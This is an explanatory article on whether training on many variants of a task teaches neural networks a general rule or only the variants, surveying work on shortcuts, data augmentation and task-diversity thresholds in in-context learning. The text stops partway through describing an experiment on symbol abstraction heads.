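# Does training on many task variants teach models general rules or only the variants?

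## What is the difference between learning a rule and learning its variants?

In machine learning, generalisation is a trained model's ability to handle cases that were not in its training data. A neural network learns by adjusting its weights, the numerical strengths of its internal connections, until its outputs match the answers in a set of examples. Many procedures can fit the same examples, but only some also give right answers on new cases. A high score on the examples does not show which kind of procedure the network has learned.

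Suppose a language model correctly answers "Ada has 14 apples and gives Rob 5. How many apples does Ada have left?" but fails when the numbers change to 17 and 6. The usual fix is to train the model on a few hundred copies of the problem with different numbers and the correct answers. Its score on renumbered problems then goes up. The model may have learned to subtract, or it may only have seen enough apple problems to answer similar ones. The dispute over which of these happens predates today's language models.

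### Terms

Each renumbered copy is a variant, which is a changed version of a task whose answer follows from the same rule as the original. Data augmentation means adding variants to the training data. The variants can come from a transformation (such as rotating a picture), a template with blanks, or another model that writes them. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2023) gives a template close to the apple problem: "If α gives β 5 γ, how many γ does β have?", where names and objects replace the Greek letters. A task family is all the instances that one rule or generator can produce.

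A rule is a procedure that gives the right answer for every case in its domain, whatever the case's values or surface features. In the apple problems, the rule is to subtract the number of apples Ada gave away from the number she had. A shortcut gives right answers on the training data but fails on some cases where the rule still works. "Subtract the second number in the text from the first" is a shortcut that gives the right answer to every apple problem.

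Training data can grow in depth, the number of examples per task family, or in breadth, the number of families. Five hundred apple problems that differ only in their numbers have a depth of 500 and a breadth of one. In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) trained models on generated grid puzzles and varied both depth, from 10 to 100 examples per family, and breadth, from 60 to 193 families. Task diversity is a looser term for how many different tasks the data include and how much of the space of possible tasks they cover.

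Training on the copies would normally be fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. A large language model can also work out a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. Test cases are in-distribution if the tester draws them in the same way as the training data, and out-of-distribution otherwise.

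### Four levels of test

Suppose the training copies use whole numbers from 1 to 20 and always put the larger number first. At least two procedures other than the rule would answer every training problem correctly. One is a lookup table that stores an answer for each ordered pair of numbers. Another is the shortcut of subtracting the second number from the first. The rows below show what each would answer as the test moves further from the training copies, with an extra row for a reversed correlation.

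| Test | Problem | Right answer | Lookup table | First number minus second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New instance | Ada has 17 apples and gives Rob 6. | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Wider range | Ada has 4,318 apples and gives Rob 1,752. | 2,566 | no entry | 2,566 |
| New kind of variation | Ada has 14 apples, 3 of them green, and gives Rob 5. | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| New rule | Ada has 14 bags with 5 apples in each. How many apples does she have? | 70 | 9 | 9 |
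| Reversed correlation | Ada gives Rob 5 of her 14 apples. | 9 | no entry | −9 |

All three procedures give the same answers at the first level, so even a score of 100 per cent there cannot show which one a model is using. Only 190 pairs fit the description, and 500 randomly drawn copies will contain about 93 per cent of them, so a model could get nearly everything right without subtracting. Testing on more problems of the same kind makes the score more precise but does not resolve the ambiguity. A failure is more informative, because it means that the training did not even produce coverage.

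Testing on larger numbers rules out the lookup table, which has no stored answers for them, but not the shortcut. Failing this test is weaker evidence against having learned the rule than it seems, because long subtractions have more steps where a model can make a mistake. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) point out in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that people also get lost in deeply nested sentences. Some researchers attribute this to limited memory rather than missing grammar, and Griffiths, Lake and colleagues note that the same explanation may apply to some failures of neural networks. In grid-puzzle experiments by Nishat and colleagues, one small model trained on small grids solved 68.5 per cent of new small-grid puzzles but only 24.3 per cent of larger ones from the same families. They consider the drop consistent with fitting to the training distribution,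 but not proof that the model had no abstract reasoning.

A failure on the green apples problem is harder to blame on the arithmetic, because the sum is still 14 − 5, which was in the training data. A model that answers 11 has gone wrong in deciding which numbers matter. A model that passes isn't using this particular shortcut, but it may be using another, such as skipping any number near a colour word. Nishat and colleagues credit controlled tests with exposing failures that don't show in an overall score. One of these tests is GSM-Symbolic, a maths benchmark that changes surface details but keeps the mathematical structure.

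The problem with the bags requires multiplication, so it isn't a variant of the subtraction problems. A model that fails it may still have learned the rule for subtraction. But a model that answers 9 has learned to subtract without learning when to do it, and knowing when a rule applies is part of knowing the rule. A model that passes has a wider ability than the one the variants exercised, but that ability may well come from the text it read before fine-tuning. This difficulty arises at every level with models that have already had extensive training. To credit the variants, an experimenter has to give the same test to the same model trained without them and compare the results.

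### Reversed correlations and rules over variables

A different kind of test reverses a correlation in the training data. In the training copies, the larger number always came first, so a model could answer correctly by subtracting the second number from the first, without working out each number's role in the problem. The last row of the table puts the smaller number first, so the rule gives 9 and the shortcut gives −9. An answer of −9 therefore shows that the model used the shortcut, while an ordinary test would only have recorded an error.

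In *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of *The Algebraic Mind* (first published in 2001), the psychologist Gary Marcus (2003) describes a small network that learned to copy four binary digits from training inputs that all ended in 0. When given 1111, the network generally returned 1110, while the people Marcus asked said 1111. Marcus notes that the network's answer is mathematically sound, since the probability of a final 1 in the training data was zero. "Copy all four digits" and "copy three digits and write 0" fit the examples equally well, so the choice between them depends on something other than the data. This is usually called an inductive bias, a tendency of the learner to favour some solutions over others.

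The experiment is part of a larger argument about what rules are. Marcus defines a rule as an operation over variables, such as y = x. A variable is a placeholder that any instance can fill, and the operation applies the same way to familiar and unfamiliar instances. By this definition, a table of memorised pairs is not a rule, however long it is. He focuses on functions like copying, where each new input needs a new output that memory alone cannot supply.

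The network fails because of how it learns. Backpropagation, the standard training algorithm, changes each connection in proportion to the activity of the unit where the connection starts, so if that unit is always 0, the connection never changes. Changes to the connections into an output unit also depend on that unit's own error, not on the errors of neighbouring units. The network therefore cannot apply what it learns about copying the first three digits to the fourth. Marcus called the region of inputs where the training examples cluster the training space, and argued that networks of this type generalise one-to-one functions inside it but not outside it.

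Augmenting the training data with a million more inputs ending in 0 would not help the network copy a final 1. Training on inputs that end in 1 may not help either if it is for another task. Marcus trained a second network to invert all sixteen inputs and to copy only those in which one chosen digit was 0, and it still could not copy 1111. Later summaries tend to omit that his claim covers only networks that spread a variable over several units and learn by backpropagation or a similarly local method. A network that represents a whole variable with a single unit can learn to copy any number from a handful of examples.

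Architecture turns out to matter a lot. Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, report that convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position of the input, do extend copying to features absent from training. Boix-Adserà and colleagues went further and proved a result on each side. Fully connected networks, the kind that Marcus criticised, fail on symbols they never saw in training, no matter how much data they get. Transformers, the design behind most large language models, can succeed. For tasks where the answer is a number that depends on the template, the error on a string x that matches a template z satisfies, with high probability,

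|f̂(x) − f*(z)| ≤ C√(log(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ)

where f̂(x) is the model's answer, f*(z) the right one, n the number of training samples, δ a small allowed chance of failure and C a constant that depends on the task and the model. The interesting quantity is ρ, the diversity of the data. It is large when no single symbol fills the blanks much more often than the others. More samples shrink the first term only. A developer who generates ten thousand apple problems about Ada and Rob leaves the second term untouched.

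This only partly answers Marcus. The proof covers a one-layer transformer of unlimited width in which only the last layer is trained. Boix-Adserà and colleagues also prove that transformers with large internal vectors fail at copying, Marcus's favourite case, when they have not seen the symbol before, unless the designer adds one trainable number to each attention head (the component that passes information between positions in the text).

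### Looking inside the model

If a rule is an operation over variables, researchers could look for those variables inside a model. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) looked for them in GPT-OSS, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. The model represents its input as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. They approximated those vectors with a formula that assigns one vector to each element of an expression and another to each position, combines each pair using an operation called the tensor product, and adds up the results. An experimenter can use this formula to subtract "3 in this position" from the model's internal state and add "8 in this position".

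They made that swap while the model worked on −2 + 3 × −4, which equals −14. If the answer follows the rule, it should change to −34. Edits of this type gave the required answer 97.8 per cent of the time. The average across 31 types of edit in arithmetic, logic, code and English grammar was 90.3 per cent.

That is good evidence that the model holds the numbers in something like slots and that its answer depends on their contents. It is weaker evidence about the procedure it applies to them, because the numbers ran only from −9 to 9, and a large internal table that took its inputs from the slots would pass the same test. Marcus had already made a similar point about tensor products, which bind an instance to a variable but need further machinery to carry out the operation. Internal edits are therefore most useful when combined with a test on a wider range of numbers.

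### Buying skill with data

François Chollet, who created the ARC grid puzzles, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that unlimited training data can produce any level of skill at a known task, even in a system that barely generalises. His example is a program that stores every situation it has met with the right response, and treats a new situation like the nearest stored one. Its ability to generalise is fixed and small. Yet with enough samples, packed densely enough over the space of situations, it can solve any task for which someone can generate unlimited data, including any video game. This argument does not depend on what a network looks like inside.

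He had a real example in OpenAI Five, a system that beat top players at the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. Within days of it opening to the public, players well below champion level had found ways to beat it reliably.

Chollet also distinguishes what is new to the system from what is new to its developer. This matters for the four levels because they measure distance from the training data, which augmentation changes. A developer who sees the model fail on the green apples problem can add a thousand problems with irrelevant sentences to the training data. The next such problem is then a new instance, which makes the test easier, so the improved score is still little evidence that the model has learned a general rule.

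None of this proves that any particular model works like the storage program. In 2019 Chollet thought the evidence suggested that deep learning models did. His position had softened by January 2026, when *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) granted that reasoning systems, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, show "non-zero fluid intelligence" and can adapt to tasks somewhat removed from their existing knowledge. Chollet and his colleagues still say this ability depends on how well the training data cover the broader domain. They also warn that a model can overfit even a secret test if the test resembles the public training set closely enough, though they could not say how large the effect was.

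### Learning a rule by degrees

Griffiths and colleagues doubt that real systems divide neatly into those that have a rule and those that don't. They describe neural networks as approximating symbolic systems, and say the truth about whether networks implement such systems or differ from them in kind "likely falls somewhere in between". Chollet likewise treats generality as a spectrum. People apply rules imperfectly too. Like language models, they let their knowledge of the world interfere when they judge whether an argument is logically valid. Marcus himself cites an experiment in which people adjusted to false feedback about where they were pointing. The adjustment was strongest at the trained locations and faded quickly with distance.

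The apple problem shows why this reply is persuasive. A model might subtract correctly up to six digits and ignore most irrelevant sentences, but make mistakes when one of them mentions a price. Under the strict definition, it lacks the rule. But it would be just as wrong to say that it has learned only its variants, because it handles many cases unlike any it was trained on. It is more useful to report how far problems can differ from the training variants before the model fails.

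Under the graded view, if every failure can be interpreted as partial learning of the rule, no result can count against the claim that a model has learned it. An experimenter who takes this view therefore has to say beforehand how much the test differs from the training variants and what answers the most likely shortcut would produce on it.

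## Why would extra variants change what a model learns?

Training lowers a model's loss, a number that measures how far its answers are from the correct ones. Variants affect what the model learns by changing this number. Suppose a developer has n examples, each with an input xᵢ and an answer yᵢ, and draws transformations g at random from a probability distribution Q. A transformation might change the names in an apple problem, change its numbers or rotate a picture. The augmented loss of a model f is

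L(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ E_{g∼Q} [ℓ(f(gxᵢ), gyᵢ)]

where ℓ is the loss on one example, gxᵢ is the transformed input, gyᵢ is the correct answer to it, and E is the average over all the transformations that Q can produce. A rotated cat is still a cat, but the answer to an apple problem goes from 9 to 11 when 14 − 5 becomes 17 − 6. Nobody computes this average in full. At each step, the training program draws one random transformation per example. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, show that the resulting steps follow the gradient of the averaged loss, apart from random noise.

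If two functions give the same answer to every input that Q can produce from the examples, the sum is the same for both. The subtraction rule and the shortcut "first number minus second" therefore both have zero loss on apple problems that put the larger number first, however many copies the developer adds. If Q also produces problems that put the smaller number first, the shortcut no longer has zero loss. But "subtract the smaller number from the larger" still does, at least until Q also produces problems with a third, irrelevant number. Each change to Q rules out some functions, but others still have the same loss as the rule as long as Q leaves out part of the rule's domain. Which of these functions the model learns depends on its architecture, starting weights and training procedure (its inductive bias).

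### What averaging guarantees

Chen and colleagues prove a benefit under two assumptions. First, the transformations must form a group, meaning that combining any two gives another one in the group and that each can be undone. Second, a transformed example must be exactly as likely to occur as the original. Swapping names in apple problems can meet both conditions, but adding a sentence about green apples fails the first, because adding another sentence doesn't remove it.

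Given these assumptions, take any quantity f(x) computed from the data and replace it with f̄(x), its average over all transformed versions of x. The mean stays the same and the variance splits into two parts:

Var f(X) = Var f̄(X) + E[Var_g f(gX)]

The second part is the variation among versions of the same example, and averaging removes it. The averaged estimate therefore has the same bias and at most the same variance. In a simple case adapted from Chen and colleagues, a statistician has to estimate the mean of a bell curve from a single observation, 3, and knows that the curve is symmetric around zero. An observation of −3 was equally likely, so the statistician averages the estimates 3 and −3 to get 0, the true mean.

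This explains why augmentation is so useful when data are scarce, but it is less help in determining whether models learn general rules. Averaging leaves bias unchanged, so a learner with a systematic error keeps it. And if transformed examples are as likely as the originals, they already belong to the population that the developer sampled, so the theorem does not cover cases outside that population. When transformed examples are only approximately as likely as the originals, averaging still reduces variance but adds some bias, and augmentation can do more harm than good.

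### Two ways that variants can favour the rule

Variants can correct a systematic error if they make a shortcut fail. *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* (Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues, 2025) studies data in which a hidden common cause creates a misleading correlation between input and answer. The transformed inputs don't have to be as likely as the originals, but the right answer must stay the same. Such a transformation works like an experiment that resets part of the input at random, and it reduces the error if that part carries the misleading correlation. For example, if the cats in a set of photographs are mostly indoors and the dogs mostly outdoors, random backgrounds would help, but random rotations probably wouldn't. The paper's proofs cover linear models with unlimited data, and it also includes simulations and some experiments on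 real data.

Extra variants can also change what a model learns by increasing the storage that memorising requires. Suppose, with invented numbers, that storing the subtraction rule takes 500 bits and storing each memorised variant takes 20. Ten variants take 200 bits to memorise, so a learner that prefers the shorter description will memorise them. At 25 variants the two descriptions are the same length, and at 1,000 the memorised list takes 20,000 bits while the rule still takes 500.

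The number of variants matters less than how many of them a shortcut gets wrong, because a shortcut, like the general rule, takes no extra bits for the variants it solves. Say that the shortcut "first number minus second" takes 100 bits to store and the general rule takes 500. Adding problems with the larger number first will never make the rule the shorter option, because the shortcut already solves them. But if one variant in ten breaks the shortcut, the learner has to store each of those as an exception, at 20 bits apiece. The shortcut and its exceptions then reach 500 bits at 20 exceptions, or 200 variants. If only one variant in a hundred breaks the shortcut, it takes 2,000 variants to reach the same point.

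This argument assumes that the learner prefers short descriptions. Ordinary training does not explicitly minimize description length, and a network with millions of spare weights may have room to memorize all the variants. Experiments are needed to test whether real networks switch from memorizing to learning the general rule at some number of variants, and if so, at what number.

### Weak features against strong ones

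In *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020) tested the first mechanism on a toy problem. A small network classified sequences of ten numbers as 1 or 0. The weak feature, or shortcut, was the presence of the number 2. The strong feature always determined the right answer. Depending on the run, it was a 1 anywhere in the sequence, a duplicated number at the start, the same number at both ends, or two identical neighbours anywhere. In the initial 200,000 training examples, the weak and strong features always appeared together or not at all, so either one predicted the answer perfectly. The test sequences used a separate vocabulary so that the network could not succeed by memorising pairs of numbers.

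The researchers then added up to 100,000 each of two types of counterexample. Weak-only counterexamples contain a 2 but lack the strong feature, so the answer is 0. Strong-only counterexamples have the strong feature but no 2, so the answer is 1. Across 1,191 trained networks, adding weak-only examples clearly improved accuracy on new weak-only cases (a regression coefficient of 0.37) but had no detectable effect on strong-only cases (0.03). Adding strong-only examples improved accuracy on strong-only cases (0.46) and slightly reduced it on weak-only cases (−0.14).

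Adding counterexamples often lowered accuracy on some sequences before it helped overall. At first the networks behaved as if they were following the rule "answer 1 if there is a 2, otherwise 0". A strong-only counterexample is a sequence without a 2 whose answer is 1, and the easiest way to fit a few of these is to answer 1 more often whenever there is no 2. Up to about 2,000 counterexamples, or 1 per cent of the training data, accuracy rose on strong-only sequences but stayed flat or fell on sequences with neither feature. A network that does not detect the strong feature cannot tell these two groups apart, so it can only improve on one by getting worse on the other. Jha and colleagues checked this by comparing how often the networks answered 1 in each group. The difference hardly changed in this first phase, but with more counterexamples it grew, and accuracy rose on all types of sequence.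 A developer who tested only on the added type would have seen steady improvement and missed the early drop in accuracy on other sequences.

The results also depended heavily on how hard the strong feature was to detect. Jha and colleagues measured this difficulty in bits, which here, unlike in the invented example, means the information needed to encode the correct labels with the help of a network that is learning to predict them. A feature that the network learns slowly therefore scores high. The scores ranged from 280 bits for a 1 anywhere in the sequence to about 250,000 for identical neighbours. With the easiest feature, the networks learned the right rule even when the two features occurred together 10,000 times for every weak-only example. With the hardest, they failed to learn it even at a one-to-one ratio. They stopped relying on the 2 but did not properly use the duplicate instead,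 except when the training data also contained very many strong-only examples. When there were ten strong-only examples or none, no number of weak-only examples improved accuracy on strong-only cases.

That is a problem for the usual practice, because developers can easily generate weak-only counterexamples from templates, such as sentence pairs that share most of their words but differ in meaning. The benefit extended to sequences of unfamiliar numbers, but for the harder features it was mostly limited to the type of counterexample that the original data lacked and the experimenters had added. Jha and colleagues used one weak feature, one strong feature and a network without prior training, and they left open whether large pretrained language models behave the same way.

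### A rule and its exceptions in one network

The memorisation-cost argument treats the rule and the list as alternatives. English speakers need both, since they form "jumped" by rule and have to remember "went". Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, analyse a simplified version of this situation that they can solve mathematically. Each input x is a list of d random numbers. With probability 1 − ε, its label follows the rule

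y = sign(w⋆·x/√d)

where w⋆ is a hidden list of weights. With probability ε, the label is a coin flip, which they call a fact. The learner sees n labelled inputs without knowing which are facts. It then has to apply the rule to new inputs and also reproduce the labels of the facts it saw in training. During training, facts are indistinguishable from wrong labels. The difference is that remembering them now counts as a success.

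A linear classifier cannot do both well. Even if it found w⋆ exactly, it would get half of the facts wrong. Kernel regression, which answers by comparing an input with every training input, has a way out. For two inputs with overlap ρ, a simple kernel of the relevant type measures their similarity as

K(ρ) = μ₁²ρ + μ⋆²ρ²

The first term is for learning the rule and the second is for memory. In 10,000 dimensions, two random inputs typically have an overlap of about 0.01. Squaring this gives 0.0001, so the second term has very little effect on new inputs. But a training input's overlap with itself is 1, so the second term counts in full there. The learner can therefore store an exception without changing its answers to other inputs much.

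Farné and colleagues derive the best balance between the two terms. For regression with squared error it is

μ₁/μ⋆ = (π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1)^(−1/2)

which comes to about 1.03 when a tenth of the labels are facts and 0.44 when half of them are. At this balance, the learner recalls every fact and also applies the rule as accurately as any kernel in this class can. With more weight on the first term, it can still learn the rule equally well, but only with regularisation (a penalty on large weights) that makes it forget some facts. With more weight on the second, it learns the rule less well. For another common loss function, the hinge loss, the best settings for the two goals are close but do not coincide.

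Accuracy on the rule was still modest in absolute terms. With a tenth of the labels as facts and about 2.2 examples per dimension, the lowest error rate on new inputs was 20.8 per cent when training used squared error. One kernel trained with the hinge loss reached 20.3 per cent, and the theoretical minimum for any method was 20.1 per cent. A hundred times as many examples cuts the kernel's error only about tenfold, while the error of the best possible method falls about a hundredfold. Farné and colleagues leave open whether a neural network could match the faster rate and still remember the facts.

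Farné and colleagues also tested real images. The rule was to label cats +1 and dogs −1, and the facts were 1,228 pictures of cars with random labels. The four-layer network that did best on new cats and dogs still recalled the label of every car. A two-layer network of the same type reached its best performance only with some loss of recall, and the loss was much larger in a network with random, untrained features. They caution that depth alone may not explain the difference. The images also make the test easier, since the facts are all about cars and the rule never applies to cars.

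These results show that in at least some cases a model can memorise its training variants and also learn the rule, so a model that can recite the variants may still have learned the rule. They also weaken the memorisation-cost argument, because a network with enough spare capacity can learn the rule without losing the memorised variants. They do not show that the rule extends far beyond the training data. In both the mathematical model and the image experiment, the new inputs came from the same distribution as the training examples for the rule, which is the easiest of the four levels of test. The rule in the mathematical model was also linear, and the kernels already included a linear term that could represent it.

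A network can contain a general solution that doesn't show in its answers. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), small networks were trained on data with many wrong answers to learn modular addition, where sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. They memorised the wrong answers faster than the right ones. The larger of these networks also formed an internal structure that generalised, but training to fit the wrong answers suppressed it in their output.

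Closely related exceptions can also interfere with the rule. In *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, Cheng and Lippl (2026) gave models an ordering to learn, along with one exception to it. In the ordering, if A ranks above B and B ranks above C, then A ranks above C. The models could learn both the ordering and the exception, but only with suitable internal representations of the items, which they did not need when there was no exception. Language models fine-tuned on ordered relations generalised the ordering but made the kind of systematic mistakes that Cheng and Lippl had predicted.

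## How much variety does a small network need before it learns the rule?

If storing every variant takes more capacity than storing the rule, a network should switch from memorising to using the rule once the number of variants passes some threshold. Finding that threshold requires a task where a perfect memoriser and a perfect rule-follower would give different answers, and where both sets of answers are easy to calculate. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) uses linear regression, which means estimating the weights that connect inputs to an output.

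### Two ideal predictors

Each of their tasks has a hidden vector w of eight weights. A prompt contains up to 16 pairs of an input x and an output y, where

y = w·x + ε

and ε is random noise with variance σ². A small transformer has to predict each y from its x and the pairs before it, so it has to work out w from the prompt. Raventós and colleagues drew M weight vectors from a bell curve and trained the transformer on those alone, with new inputs and new noise in every prompt. Each vector is a variant. The rule is to fit weights to whatever pairs the prompt contains.

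A perfect memoriser would store all M vectors and check which of them could have produced the pairs. Its estimate of w is a weighted average of the stored vectors:

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢw⁽ⁱ⁾, with pᵢ ∝ exp(−Σⱼ(yⱼ − w⁽ⁱ⁾·xⱼ)²/2σ²)

A stored vector that fits the pairs badly gets a share pᵢ close to zero. No other method has a lower expected error on the training tasks. The best method for tasks from the whole bell curve is ridge regression, which stores no tasks at all:

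ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

Here X holds the inputs from the prompt, y holds their outputs and I is the identity matrix.

For example, suppose each input is a single number, the training set has only two slopes, 1 and 3, and the noise variance is 0.25. The prompt gives the pairs (1, 5) and (2, 10), which lie on a line of slope 5, so the right answer for an input of 3 is 15. The memoriser uses a slope of 3, the nearer of its two, and predicts 9. Ridge regression estimates a slope of about 4.8 and predicts 14.3.

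With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memoriser, doing as well as possible on the training tasks and badly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, its answers moved towards those of ridge regression, and at 32,768 tasks it did as well as ridge regression even on new tasks far from any in training. It had seen each training task roughly 3,900 times by then, so it had many chances to memorise them. The memoriser would also have had a lower training loss, so the transformer learned the rule even though the rule was not the best solution to the problem it was trained on.

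Raventós and colleagues compared the transformer with a memoriser whose stored vectors they had blurred by the best possible amount, and the transformer did better on new tasks. This suggests that its success didn't come simply from storing the training vectors so imprecisely that they blurred into something like the full bell curve.

Raventós and colleagues then gave the transformer more prompts per task without adding tasks. The extra prompts moved it away from ridge regression when there were 1,024 to 16,384 tasks, but closer to it when there were 32,768 or more. They call the point between these ranges a task-diversity threshold. The threshold roughly doubled each time they doubled the number of weights in each regression task, from 8 to 16 to 32. That is slow compared with the number of vectors needed to cover the space, which rises exponentially with its dimension.

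Other set-ups have much lower thresholds. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) covers tasks whose output depends on one weighted sum of the inputs. With 24 inputs and a fixed total of 1.2 million prompts, the predicted crossover is near 40 tasks, and in the experiment it fell between 24 and 48. Adding tasks meant fewer prompts for each. As the number of tasks grew, a learner with fixed features got better on new tasks but worse on the training tasks, while one that could change its features mostly just got better on new tasks.

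### Coverage as well as number

These experiments drew the new tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks, so they were only a new-instance test. The number of tasks also doesn't measure how similar the tasks are. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, tested transformers on tasks from outside the training region. Each task is defined by a weight vector with ten components and a length of one, which is a point on a sphere. The training vectors came only from a cap around one pole, and the test vectors came from narrow bands at every distance from that pole, including the far side.

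When the cap's half-angle was below about 120 degrees, the transformers did well on tasks inside the cap and worse on tasks outside it. Above that angle, they did about equally well on all tasks. Noise in the outputs raised the threshold to about 135 degrees. The ideal predictor for a cap never gives an estimate outside the cap, so the transformers that generalised here also did so by not learning the optimal solution to their training problem.

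This result is less impressive than the angles make it seem, because most of the surface of a ten-dimensional sphere lies near its equator. A 120-degree cap covers about 94 per cent of the surface, and a 135-degree cap covers more than 99 per cent. Training on half the sphere was not enough for the network to learn the rule. Still, the uncovered part holds the tasks least like those in training, with weights pointing in nearly the opposite direction from the pole, and a network that had only memorised its training tasks would get those badly wrong.

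Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 models to see how coverage interacts with the number of training tasks, which ranged from 4 to 2,048. With too few tasks, the models fitted the training tasks and failed on all others. With many tasks from a narrow cap, they could solve new tasks inside the cap but not outside it. The models needed both many tasks and a wide cap to solve tasks everywhere. A developer who keeps adding variants of one kind can therefore get a model that passes every test on new variants of that kind but still fails on a wider range.

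The relationship between the tasks matters too. In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified transformer whose training tasks come from several groups, each using some of the possible directions for w. Suppose one group uses directions 1 and 2 and another uses directions 1 and 3. Kwon and colleagues prove that the model can then solve tasks that combine directions 2 and 3, even though no training task did. If a task uses direction 4, the error grows with the angle between the task and the space that the training tasks span. This is much like the failure of Marcus's network, which could not copy a 1 in a position that had always held a 0 in training.

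They also found that training on overlapping groups was faster than training on a single group spanning the same space. The model spends most of training learning the shared direction, then learns the others quickly.

Span cannot fully explain when ordinary transformers learn the rule. Even a 15-degree cap contains vectors in ten independent directions, so it spans the entire space, yet the transformers that Goddard and colleagues trained on narrow caps failed outside them. The proof applies to a single layer with simplified attention. None of these models was trained on straight lines and then tested on fitting curves, which would have been a new kind of variation.

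### Whether the rule survives long training

The memoriser has the lower training loss, so longer training might eventually lead the network to it. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reports results from a simplified, mathematically solvable model. With 10 training tasks, the test loss rose during training while the training loss kept falling. With 100 tasks, both losses fell.

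Raventós and colleagues had looked for this effect by training a smaller transformer for four times as long. The threshold did not move, and above it the transformer kept getting closer to ridge regression. They took this as evidence that the rule was stable, but noted that their training was finite. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. They trained transformers on regression and two other kinds of task. With a moderate number of tasks, the transformers first approached the general predictor and later drifted to the memorising one.

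For larger numbers of tasks, the disagreement is partly about how to measure distance. Raventós and colleagues measured how far the transformer was from the general predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues compared that with its distance from the memorising predictor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two predictors are 10 units apart and the transformer starts 2 units from the general one and 9 from the memorising one. If those distances fall to 1.8 and 8.5, the transformer has moved closer to the rule by the first measure, but by the second it has shifted towards memorisation, because it moved 0.5 units closer to the memorising predictor and only 0.2 closer to the general one. Wurgaft and colleagues saw this pattern with 256 and 512 tasks. They think the transformer would probably start moving away from the rule if training went on long enough, but their runs did not last that long. Their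 results therefore show that memorisation keeps growing above the threshold, but not that the rule is always lost.

Their explanation adds training time to the memorisation-cost argument. After N training steps on D tasks, the log odds that the network follows the memorising predictor instead of the general one are

η(N, D) = γN^(1−α)ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)^β

ΔL is the memoriser's advantage in training loss, and the second term is the extra complexity of storing D tasks. The constants α, β and γ are fitted to the network's answers. Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the network follows the rule. The loss term grows with N and can overtake the complexity term, at which point the network switches to memorising. More tasks delay the switch, and it may never happen if the two predictors give almost the same answers, because ΔL is then very small. Once fitted, the formula predicted the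 transformers' answers very well, explaining 97 per cent of the variance on average in linear regression. Wider networks had a smaller complexity penalty and memorised more.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found signs of two separate thresholds in the number of training tasks. Their tasks were Markov chains, which are random sequences where the probability of the next symbol depends only on the current one. A model can predict the next symbol by identifying which training chain produced the prompt and using that chain's memorised probabilities, or by a general method, counting which symbols have followed the current one so far in the prompt. With fewer than about 94 chains, their two-layer transformer memorised them. Above that number, it learned the general method first, then memorised the chains if training went on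 long enough. Above a second threshold of about 7,000 chains, they expect it to keep the general method indefinitely.

The second number is an extrapolation, because a network can't be trained indefinitely. Gibson and colleagues estimated it from how the delay before memorisation grew as they added chains. A separate estimate came from partial memorisation, where a network memorises some of its training chains but not others. Beyond about 256 chains, the share memorised fell steadily, and the trend reaches zero at about 5,000.

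The first threshold depends on how quickly the network develops a general circuit relative to one that memorises the chains. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the general circuit, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorisation by giving the network each chain's identity, it rose about tenfold. The training data had the same variety in each case, so the threshold of 94 does not depend on the data alone. The second threshold seems to depend on how many chains the network can store and retrieve.

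### A task with two patterns

The researchers who used regression inferred the network's method mainly from its answers, while Gibson and colleagues also traced the circuits that produced them. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, also examined the network's internals, on a task with a simpler rule. Each prompt has five tokens, the units of text a language model reads, which are arbitrary symbols in this task. The first three follow the pattern ABA or ABB, and the last two begin a second example of the same pattern. After "kip dax kip lo fen" the correct next token is "lo", and after "kip dax dax lo fen" it is "fen". Each prompt uses four different tokens, chosen at random from a vocabulary of V tokens. The main model has about 86 million weights and starts untrained, with the same architecture as GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language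 model from OpenAI.

Li and Webb found three attention heads in the first layer that seem to identify the pattern. At the third token, these heads attend to whichever earlier token matches it, the first in ABA and the second in ABB. Their output is similar for all prompts with the same pattern, whatever the tokens. Li and Webb call them symbol abstraction heads, the name earlier work gave similar heads in large language models. To check that the heads were not just registering the third token, Li and Webb swapped internal activity between prompts such as "kip dax dax" and "dax kip dax", which end in the same token but follow different patterns. The swap changed the answer as expected. Later layers use the pattern to choose between the last two tokens of the prompt.

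They also devised an intervention that gives each model a score. They average the internal state at the third token over many ABA prompts to get a vector e_A, and over many ABB prompts to get e_B. When the model reads a new ABA prompt, they replace its state z at that position, in every layer, with

z − e_A + e_B

If the model's answer depends on a general signal for the pattern, the model should now complete the prompt as if the pattern were ABB. The flip rate is the share of prompts where the answer switches this way, including ABB prompts where it switches in the opposite direction. Li and Webb measured the flip rate when each model first reached 95 per cent accuracy, and compared models whose training data varied in four ways.

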